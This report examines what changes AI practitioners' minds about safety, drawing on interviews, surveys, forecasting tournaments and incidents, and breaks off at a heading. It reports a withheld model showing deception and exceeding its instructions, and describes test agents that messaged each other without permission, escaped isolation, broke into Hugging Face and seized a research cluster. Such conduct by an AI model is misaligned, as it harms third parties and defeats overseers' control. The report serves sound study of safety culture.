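# What actually changes AI practitioners' minds about safety practices

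## Attitudes, intentions and conduct: what has to change and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners are people who research, build, test or deploy AI systems as paid or academic work. The term covers a doctoral student training a small language model, a bank's engineer connecting a purchased model to customer accounts, and the manager at a large AI company who decides when a new model goes on sale. A safety practice is anything these people or their employers do to reduce the harm a system may cause. Examples are testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, documenting its training data and known faults, reporting incidents, and holding a model back when the tests go badly.

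On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Governments, charities, journalists and colleagues all try to influence practitioners, partly because practitioners can see things that outsiders cannot, including the strongest models, which companies have for months before anyone else can examine them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release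 their most powerful internal models, and that some fear executives will put profit first. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons.

Such a report is hard to interpret because "many" is not a count, and employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than those who don't. Even a perfect count would show only what the staff believe, and a company can release a model that half its engineers distrust.

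### Four outcomes

An effort to make AI work safer can change four things. An attitude is what a person believes or favours, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. An intention is what a person says they will do. Individual conduct is what that person then does, as far as records show. Organisational practice is what the employer does routinely, regardless of which staff are involved, such as requiring tests, delaying releases and reporting incidents.

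The theory of planned behaviour is psychologists' standard account of how the first three connect. According to *The utility of the integrated behavior change model*, intention is the most immediate cause of behaviour, and it depends on three things: attitude, the subjective norm (the social pressure a person perceives) and perceived behavioural control (the person's estimate of how easy or hard the behaviour would be). An engineer who has come to think testing important may therefore still have no plan to test anything, because her team would find it odd or because she has no access to the machines. The theory covers only the individual, not what an employer does with the result.

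Medical researchers already measure intentions and behaviour separately. *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, a systematic review, included only studies that measured clinicians' intentions first and their behaviour afterwards, and it distinguished observed behaviour from reported behaviour. The separation matters because a medium-to-large change in intention tends to bring only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, as *The Role of Psychological Factors in Young Adult Snacking* notes, citing earlier work by Webb and Sheeran. This shortfall is called the intention–behaviour gap.

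An invented example shows how a change in attitude can fail to change conduct. Hanna is an engineer at a firm that sells travel agencies an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In March she goes, rather sceptically, to a talk where the speaker shows an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page. She leaves convinced that firms like hers should test for this. Her attitude has changed, but she doesn't plan to do anything about it because testing is another team's job.

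In April a colleague she respects mentions that he writes such tests himself, and Hanna forms an intention: she tells her manager that she will write some before the June release. In May two large customers find a billing fault. She spends the month on it, and the June release goes out without the tests. Her intention was sincere, but her conduct has not changed since February.

Suppose instead that she finds the time to write 50 tests, and the agent obeys the hidden instruction in six of them. The release manager thanks her but ships on schedule, because no rule makes the release depend on the results and a competitor launched the week before. She has changed her own conduct without changing the firm's practice, and nobody runs the tests after she leaves in September.

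Change can also start with conduct. If a big customer's contract requires hidden-instruction tests, the firm will make them compulsory, and engineers who never heard the talk and think the tests are a waste of time will run them before every release. An evaluator who surveyed only those engineers' beliefs would record a failure, even though their conduct had changed.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

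Workplace training specialists have ranked evidence on a ladder since the 1950s, from participants' reactions at the bottom to results at the top. The version below suits attempts to influence AI practitioners. Its figures are invented and describe the talk Hanna attended.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | The audience rates the talk 4.6 out of 5 | Whether anyone changed their mind |
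| Self-reported belief change | 70% say they now take hidden instructions more seriously | Whether they will do anything about it |
| Self-reported action | Three months later, 40% say they have written a test | Whether the tests exist |
| Observed action | Code records show new tests by 25% | Whether they would have written them anyway |
| Observed action with a comparison group | Code records show new tests by 25% of the audience, and by 20% of engineers who applied for a seat and lost the draw | Whether their employers ship anything differently, and for how long |

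An evaluator with only the top row would call the talk a triumph. The bottom row credits it with five engineers in a hundred.

The order is only a default, because observation done carelessly can be worse than asking people carefully. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, another medical review, compares several ways of finding out what doctors do. In three studies, clinicians scored 65.6%, 54.0% and 45.8% when assessed from medical records, and 76.2%, 68.0% and 61.7% when assessed by standardised patients, who are actors trained to present a case and note how the doctor handles it. The most likely reason for the difference is that doctors did things they didn't record. Code records and incident logs may omit safety work in the same way.

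A company's published policy is easy to mistake for a record of conduct. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these documents against a list of criteria. It gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture, citing the framework's mention of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. That score is fair as a rating of the document, but the framework, like Hanna's promise to her manager, is evidence of stated intentions rather than conduct.

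### Four ways a result can mislead

Self-report bias is the difference between what people say about themselves and what a direct measure would show. Suppose 30 of 100 engineers run a certain test. After a workshop, 60 say they run it, but logs show that 35 do. The self-reports suggest an increase of 30 engineers, when the actual increase is five. Researchers often find such gaps when they can check. In *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy*, patients reported taking 95.1% of their medication on average, while the objective measure showed 76.0%.

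People misjudge their own work even when they aren't trying to look good. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Comparing the two sets of tasks showed that AI had lengthened the work by 19%. The programmers recorded the task times themselves, so the result is evidence against relying on overall impressions formed at the end, not against every form of self-report. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a guide to AI, but the finding about self-assessment still holds.

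Self-reports can also understate good practice. In one study in the review of clinical measures, doctors appeared to under-report the actions that a case required and over-report the less essential ones. An evaluator therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage.

A low response rate can make survey results misleading. Say 200 people finish a course and 50 answer the follow-up survey, of whom 40 say they have changed how they work. That is 80% of respondents, but the share of all participants who changed could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 150 non-respondents did, to 95%, if all of them did. The survey alone cannot narrow that range, though it seems reasonable to guess that people with nothing to report are less likely to reply.

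A selection effect is a result that comes from who took part rather than from what the programme did. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 engineers volunteer for a safety course, and 24 of those 40 already keep incident logs, compared with 12 of the 60 who don't volunteer. Even if the course teaches nothing, a survey the following month will find that 60% of the trained engineers keep logs, compared with 20% of the untrained. Workplace wellness programmes in the US have produced this pattern. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* describes two of them, in which 35% and 56% of eligible employees took part. In the programme with the higher take-up, participants were already healthier than their colleagues before it began, having spent less on medical care the year before and gone to the gym more often.

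Selection can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. METR, the research group behind the programming trial, began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reports that some developers now refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. The raw estimates were a speed-up of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks with most to gain were missing from the trial. A trial of safety training could also understate its effect if the busiest teams, which may need the training most, never sign up.

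Evaluators also have to consider the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a firm trains its engineers in January, and the share who test before release rises from 20% to 50% by June. A similar firm offers no training, but its share still rises from 20% to 45%, because engineers at both firms read about an alarming accident in March. The training therefore accounts for about five of the 30 points. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group, and they trust the estimate most when people are chosen for the training by lottery. AI safety programmes seldom use lotteries, and many have no comparison group.

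### Why one changed mind may leave an organisation as it was

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation raise safety concerns and whether anyone acts on them. The term comes from the international review of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every organisation it licenses to have a good safety culture. Its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines this by a collective commitment from leaders and staff to put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude and the freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC first issued a policy on that freedom in 1996, after workers at the Millstone power station faced retaliation for whistleblowing.

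People can feel free to raise a safety concern and still fail to change what happens. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, describes culture as making a safety action legitimate without ensuring that it happens. A junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. The paper's extreme case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. A few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in the cold made failure more likely. They held the right belief and acted on it, but pressures at NASA and its contractor prevented their warnings from stopping the launch.

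The same paper also describes Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. Appointing an official critic doesn't always help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality.

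All this makes culture hard to judge from outside, and single decisions can give conflicting evidence about it. Five days after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, a departing safety worker, David Robinson, published an essay calling the company's culture "broken", as reported in KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A company may withhold one model and still handle most warnings badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check not only whether safety policies exist but also whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. This requires access to staff and internal records, which readers of published frameworks do not have.

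### Six views and three disputed questions

People who want safer AI development disagree about how to achieve it. Some rely on argument and expect practitioners to change their minds when given good reasons for concern. Others think practitioners are more likely to change after seeing an accident or a demonstration in which a model misbehaves. Supporters of fellowships focus more on bringing new people into safety work than on converting established practitioners. Those who look to professional norms expect researchers to adopt a practice once their peers follow it and approve of it. Advocates of internal pressure count on employees to change their own companies through persuasion, petitions, refusals and resignations. Advocates of outside scrutiny and rules want evaluators, public rankings and laws to change what companies do, whatever their staff think.

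These views differ on three questions. The first is whether changing people's beliefs changes what they do, which researchers have tested on software developers and their security habits. The second is whether change lasts after a scare, where laboratories handling dangerous microbes have a longer record than AI companies. The third is whether voluntary commitments hold when competitors do not do the same.

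## The view that good arguments change practitioners' minds

A machine learning researcher can have a successful career without ever hearing a careful explanation of why a very capable AI system might be dangerous. She has seen films about killer robots and perhaps a headline about extinction, but neither gave her a reason to work differently. People who believe good arguments change minds think such a researcher has never heard the case for concern, rather than rejected it. They expect many researchers to take the problem seriously once a knowledgeable colleague explains it politely, in technical terms, and answers their questions.

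Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) is a hopeful account of this approach. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other doctoral students, in settings ranging from chats beside a poster to invited talks. Most were more open than he expected. They asked questions, wanted to know how they could contribute, and pointed him to relevant research he had not read.

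Listeners grew interested when Hobbhahn opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of finding out how a neural network reaches its answers. They were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with human extinction. He understood why, because he is sceptical himself when somebody predicts that fertiliser overuse will end civilisation and can't describe how. He also stopped trying to win people over. His advice became "Explain don't convince", meaning that a speaker should explain why some people work on the problem and let listeners reach their own conclusions.

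Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field after talking to him, though he doesn't give a number. He also judged for himself whether he had persuaded people, and doctoral students at a poster session may seem more interested than they are because they are being polite.

### How many researchers had met the arguments

Most of these arguments concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who later founded an outreach organisation called Arkose, interviewed 97 AI researchers. About 74 had heard of AI safety in some form, but only about 40 had heard of alignment.

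Many practitioners were still unfamiliar with AI safety concepts after AI became front-page news. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

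Participants who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it.

That interpretation is consistent with the view that arguments change minds, but the figures would look the same if worry led people to read the arguments. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, know these terms because of their job, and most of them came from a safety fellowship that Field attended. Testing whether arguments cause concern requires presenting them to people and seeing whether their concern changes.

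### The interviews of 2022

Gates did this on a larger scale than most, with 97 interviewees. Of these, 92 were researchers who had submitted work in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and five were experts recommended by others. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, the interviewee expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and then presented two arguments.

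The alignment argument holds that a highly intelligent system will fail to optimise exactly what its designers had in mind, and that this is dangerous. For example, a system told to maximise a company's sales may mislead customers, because the instruction left out everything else the company cares about. The argument from instrumental incentives adds that such a system will have a reason to stop people from shutting it down or restricting it. It would have this reason even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't make sales while it is switched off.

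Interviewees divided fairly evenly over both arguments. Those who rejected the alignment argument commonly said that:

- engineers would solve the problem in the ordinary course of developing AI;
- humans have alignment problems too, which puts the danger in proportion;
- companies would test systems and catch faults before releasing them;
- designers would not choose an objective with such consequences;
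- alignment does not have to be perfect.

The interviewees mostly responded to the argument from instrumental incentives by saying that designers would not build a system with those incentives, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large threats to humanity were more serious.

These are substantive replies, and a better explanation would not remove all of them. OpenAI's recent decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports the objection about testing, although the argument's proponents had also predicted the kind of deception that OpenAI found.

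Some interviewees changed their position during the interview. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date for it. Four of those dates were more than 200 years away, three were between 50 and 200 years away, and two were within 50 years. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an unclear answer. The 41% who said yes is too high an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

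Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. The high response rate limits how much the missing answers could change these results. Depending on how the 15 people who were not contacted or did not reply would have answered, the share of all interviewees reporting a lasting effect would be between 43% and 59%, and the share reporting a new action would be between 12% and 28%.

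It is less clear what effects the 42 were reporting, because Gates asked a yes-or-no question. Somebody who now checks AI news more often could say yes, and so could somebody who came away more sceptical. The answers were at least consistent with the interviews, since people who had told Gates then that they had changed their mind were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Nobody who had answered no during the interview reported a new action.

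Thirteen interviewees told Gates during the interview that they were interested in alignment research, and three more were already doing it. Surprisingly, none of those 16 were among the 12 people who later reported a new action.

One likely reason is that the two questions concerned changes of very different size. Gates suspects that interviewees took "would you work on alignment?" to mean "could you redirect your research?" A researcher with a grant to finish may honestly say no and still choose her next project differently or mention the problem to a colleague. The question barely applied to the three who already worked on alignment. Gates also asked it of only 55 people, mostly skipping those who had found the arguments invalid, so some of the 12 may never have been asked.

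Chance could explain the result too. The 82 people who replied included all 13 interested researchers, and a random draw of 12 names from the 82 would miss all 13 about one time in ten. The finding is weak evidence that interest prevents action, but a good reason not to use expressions of interest as a measure of success.

The interviews and the follow-up both came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so excitement over ChatGPT can't explain the answers. But the timing limits how far the answers apply to practitioners in 2026, few of whom can be as new to the subject as many of Gates's interviewees were.

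### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose offered this kind of conversation as a service, holding one-to-one calls with 311 mid-career machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the professionals had only one. The caller introduced the catastrophic risks, related safety research to the person's own expertise, and suggested particular jobs, grants or courses. Participants could set goals for Arkose to check on later, and 114 did.

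Arkose announced that 78% of these professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but according to a footnote, the figure covers only the 52% who gave feedback immediately afterwards. About 162 of the 311 who had a call gave feedback, and about 126 of them reported an acceleration. Depending on how the other 149 would have answered, the share for all 311 could be anywhere from 41% to 88%, a far wider range than the one for Gates's interviews.

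Most of the reported accelerations were small. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* covers the first 161 calls, and 86 people had answered the question. Of these, 53 expected to move up to three months faster, 12 expected to move between three and 12 months faster, three reported a significant change of direction, and 18 reported no acceleration. Arkose asked how much people thought the call *would* change their involvement, so these answers measure intentions.

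Arkose's result describes only people who accepted an invitation to discuss AI safety, and it is almost no evidence about the far larger number who ignored one. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 professionals a week and had a response rate of 2.3%. If every reply led to a call, its rates imply about 23 replies, 12 sets of feedback and nine people who reported an acceleration for every 1,000 invitations. Low response is normal for unsolicited email and does not make the calls a failure, since nine interested researchers could justify sending 1,000 emails.

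A reader asked Arkose whether it had tracked careers and publications. Arkose responded with a chart of what participants reported six months after their calls, and said that concern for their privacy made it hard to publish individual successes. The chart also relies on self-reports and has no comparison group.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building (organised efforts to bring more people into the work) and to several minor ones. The funders gave it little feedback and often none. Arkose guessed they were worried that approaching senior researchers badly might make them less interested in safety. Its feedback forms could hardly have detected this harm, since a researcher irritated by an email would not have booked a call. The closure shows only that the funders were not persuaded, and they may have had other uses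 for the money.

### Measuring beliefs before and after

Gates and Arkose asked people whether they had changed. Field's survey included an experiment that measured it. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, among them that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Software assigned each participant at random to one of four passages:

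- an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why alignment is hard;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of AI progress in the near future;
- a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction and served as the baseline.

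Field found that concern rose slightly after the reading, but none of the passages produced a statistically significant shift. This included Russell's essay, which readers thought was the most plausible.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if the groups were equal. Agreement with one important statement had limited room to rise, because 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Still, the result counts against the idea that five minutes with a good essay is enough to change a researcher's mind. Most participants had the gap in knowledge that the case for argument describes, and filling part of it changed their views little.

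An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a larger effect on some of its audience. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

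How people's estimates changed depended heavily on what they already knew. Of 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The two groups began with similar estimates, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why the experts didn't raise theirs.

This fits the claim that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but the study is a poor guide to how many practitioners a talk would persuade. The audience chose to attend, and its median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. People filled in the second survey while the speaker, who co-wrote the study, was still in the room or just leaving. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some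 may have felt social pressure to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group and no later follow-up.

### Months of debate between people who disagree

If arguments fail because people hear them too briefly, a long exchange between well-informed opponents should change more minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tested this twice.

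From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 89 experts, most of them in a field related to some threat to humanity. They forecast alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

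The typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence methodically, and easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, with no prospect of being proved wrong before 2100.

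Several participants blamed the format. They had debated dozens of questions through written comments in large, mostly anonymous teams, and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. One said they had often learned from conversations but doubted they had ever changed a belief because of a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

FRI's second project addressed some of these complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

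The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives forecasts, from the start and end of the collaboration, of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% |
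| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's five-point fall seems to have been caused at least partly by events rather than argument. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how to reason from there. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities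 would move them more than theory, and people who look to events to change minds start from this point.

The arguments may have been good even if they didn't change people's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's early predictions in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

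Superforecasters are not AI practitioners, and most of them will never decide whether to test or release a model. Their debates show how little argument can change the minds of thoughtful people who already hold a position, but the debates are weaker evidence about working researchers who have never considered the question.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Gates's question about lasting effects would count a researcher who had never thought about alignment and now does occasionally. Field's five-point scale might miss her, because she could tick "neutral" both times. FRI asked for probabilities, and someone can come to respect an argument much more without changing their estimate. Conversations may often make people take a subject seriously but seldom change how likely they think the danger is.

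Prior commitment also matters. At Harvard, the newcomers changed their views while the self-described experts kept theirs, and FRI's participants had chosen their sides before they began. But unfamiliarity alone cannot be enough to change minds, or Field's readers would have shifted more than they did.

Conversation may persuade researchers better than text because the other person can respond to their objections. If a researcher objects that companies will test their systems, the other person can ask how she would test for deception, and can drop the subject if she has a good answer. An essay's writer has to guess her objection in advance. Gates's interviewees talked for up to an hour with someone who wanted to hear their views. Participants in FRI's second project spent far longer in live conversation, but with opponents whose role was to disagree. Nobody has tested the same argument in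 both forms on similar researchers, so the advantage of conversation is a plausible guess.

The hardest problem to get around is that participants volunteer. Somebody who gives up 40 minutes to discuss AI safety with a stranger may have been about to read up on it anyway. Comparing invited researchers with uninvited ones would be little help to Arkose's successors, because at a response rate of 2.3%, any effect of the calls would be hard to detect among everyone invited. If 15 in every 100 callers did something new because of the call, that would be only three or four people per 1,000 invitations. A better method would be to randomly assign people who ask for a call to get one immediately or a year later, then compare what the two groups publish during that year. Researchers' papers are public, so this would not rely on self-report. None of the outreach projects described here used this method.

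Some researchers object to the attempt to persuade them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares academics' reaction to the suspicion one feels towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn had earlier made a similar comparison, writing that a listener who senses that the speaker wants to convert her feels as if a Jehovah's Witness had come to the door. The complaint has some basis, since the speaker often hopes that the listener will change career. Much of AI safety also grew up outside universities, with its own funders and online forum and a circle of people who often live and socialise together. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe".

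Saphra adds that safety has since become a very popular subject with computer science students. Better outreach may have contributed, but the rapid improvement of AI systems over the same years may have too. Hobbhahn credits both with making his own conversations easier.

An argument's content probably matters at least as much as its manner. In late 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three machine learning conferences, to read or watch introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI", in which a machine learning researcher discusses how systems change as they grow. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, a philosopher's argument in several steps, came last. Participants asked for evidence and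 realism, and several disliked an emphasis on fear.

The ranking is useful to anyone choosing a reading list, but Gates and Burns measured approval, not whether any of the pieces changed a reader's view of the danger. The popular pieces may have been popular because readers had to accept less to agree with them. Everyone also went through the material in a set order, which could have affected the scores.

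Interviewees who were open to alignment research told Gates that to work on it they would need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive. Hobbhahn heard much the same and began to suggest problems close to each person's existing work. For example, he would suggest that someone who trained systems by rewarding them study how to design the rewards. The drawback was that some people preferred to call their current project safety research and carry on with it.

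Hobbhahn wrote that even people who agreed that the problem was very big and knew that they could contribute "rarely change their actions". He could see why. A doctoral student has to publish, and in 2022 a move into safety meant joining a small field that many professors did not take seriously.

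## The view that events and demonstrations change minds

People who look to events to change minds think that observing a problem persuades practitioners more than a good argument that it could happen. An engineer can investigate a log in which an AI system deceived its developers, while a warning that systems might one day do this is only a prediction. Practitioners regularly see systems behave in ways that theory didn't predict, so they have good reason to discount forecasts, including alarming ones, and to trust what they can observe.

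The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate said much the same about themselves. News of an accident also reaches people who would ignore an email from Arkose.

Events can also counter particular objections. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said that designers would not choose an objective with dangerous consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI gave its models a difficult test, and they broke into another company's computers to look for the answers, an objective nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

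### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

The longest record of whether progress in AI changes researchers' beliefs comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked machine learning researchers similar questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which 352 researchers answered (21% of those contacted). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that, by about 2061, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

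That date hardly changed over the next six years, although AI systems became able to write passable prose and predict the shapes of proteins in that time. In 2019 another team asked researchers a similar question and got 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reports that the joint estimate of a small group who had answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the shift could be chance. AI Impacts' second survey, in the summer of 2022, gave 2060 again.

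ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, their forecast for when AI could automate every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey little more than a year before. The 2023 group was much larger and came from more conferences, so some of the shift may reflect who answered. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference, as the 2023 forecast was 2116 when the survey asked about automating every occupation rather than every task.

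Researchers' concern about risk did not change in step with their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, while the forecast dates did not change. In 2023, after the dates had moved much earlier, it was 70%. The increased support for safety work doesn't seem to have come from a belief that powerful AI was coming sooner.

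These forecast dates are now only of historical interest, but they still illustrate why a shorter forecast shouldn't be treated as a sign of greater caution. A researcher who comes to believe that powerful AI is 13 years closer might take up safety testing, or she might leave to found a company before competitors do.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both publicly changed their minds about AI's dangers in 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about them. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, until the latest language models persuaded him otherwise. The models seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person does, in far fewer connections, and many copies could share whatever one of them learned.

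Bengio said that ChatGPT's abilities had surprised him, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between five and 20 years. He signed a letter in March 2023 asking companies to pause training stronger systems for six months, and he turned his research towards safety.

Hinton and Bengio both cited abilities they had observed in AI systems, as the view predicts, and both then changed their work. But few practitioners are as free to act. Hinton was 75 and could afford to resign, and Bengio led his own research institute, while an engineer who comes to the same belief still has a manager who sets her tasks.

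### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of that July's incident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. Agents running a research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

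The agents found ways to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not permitted, and then to reach the internet. Some were stuck on test questions that no OpenAI model had answered correctly and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI discovered the activity after an alert on 19 July and disclosed its part in the break-in two days later. Hugging Face had already announced the attack but had not been able to identify the culprit.

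Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised but continued with it. Others refused to take part. The intrusion did not raise the models' scores.

The incident was a good demonstration for sceptics who had been waiting for one. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That behaviour closely resembles instrumental convergence, which most of the practitioners in Field's survey barely knew about. But sceptics also have grounds to discount the incident, because it happened in a test and OpenAI's later checks suggested that the safeguards on its products would have prevented it.

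### What OpenAI changed

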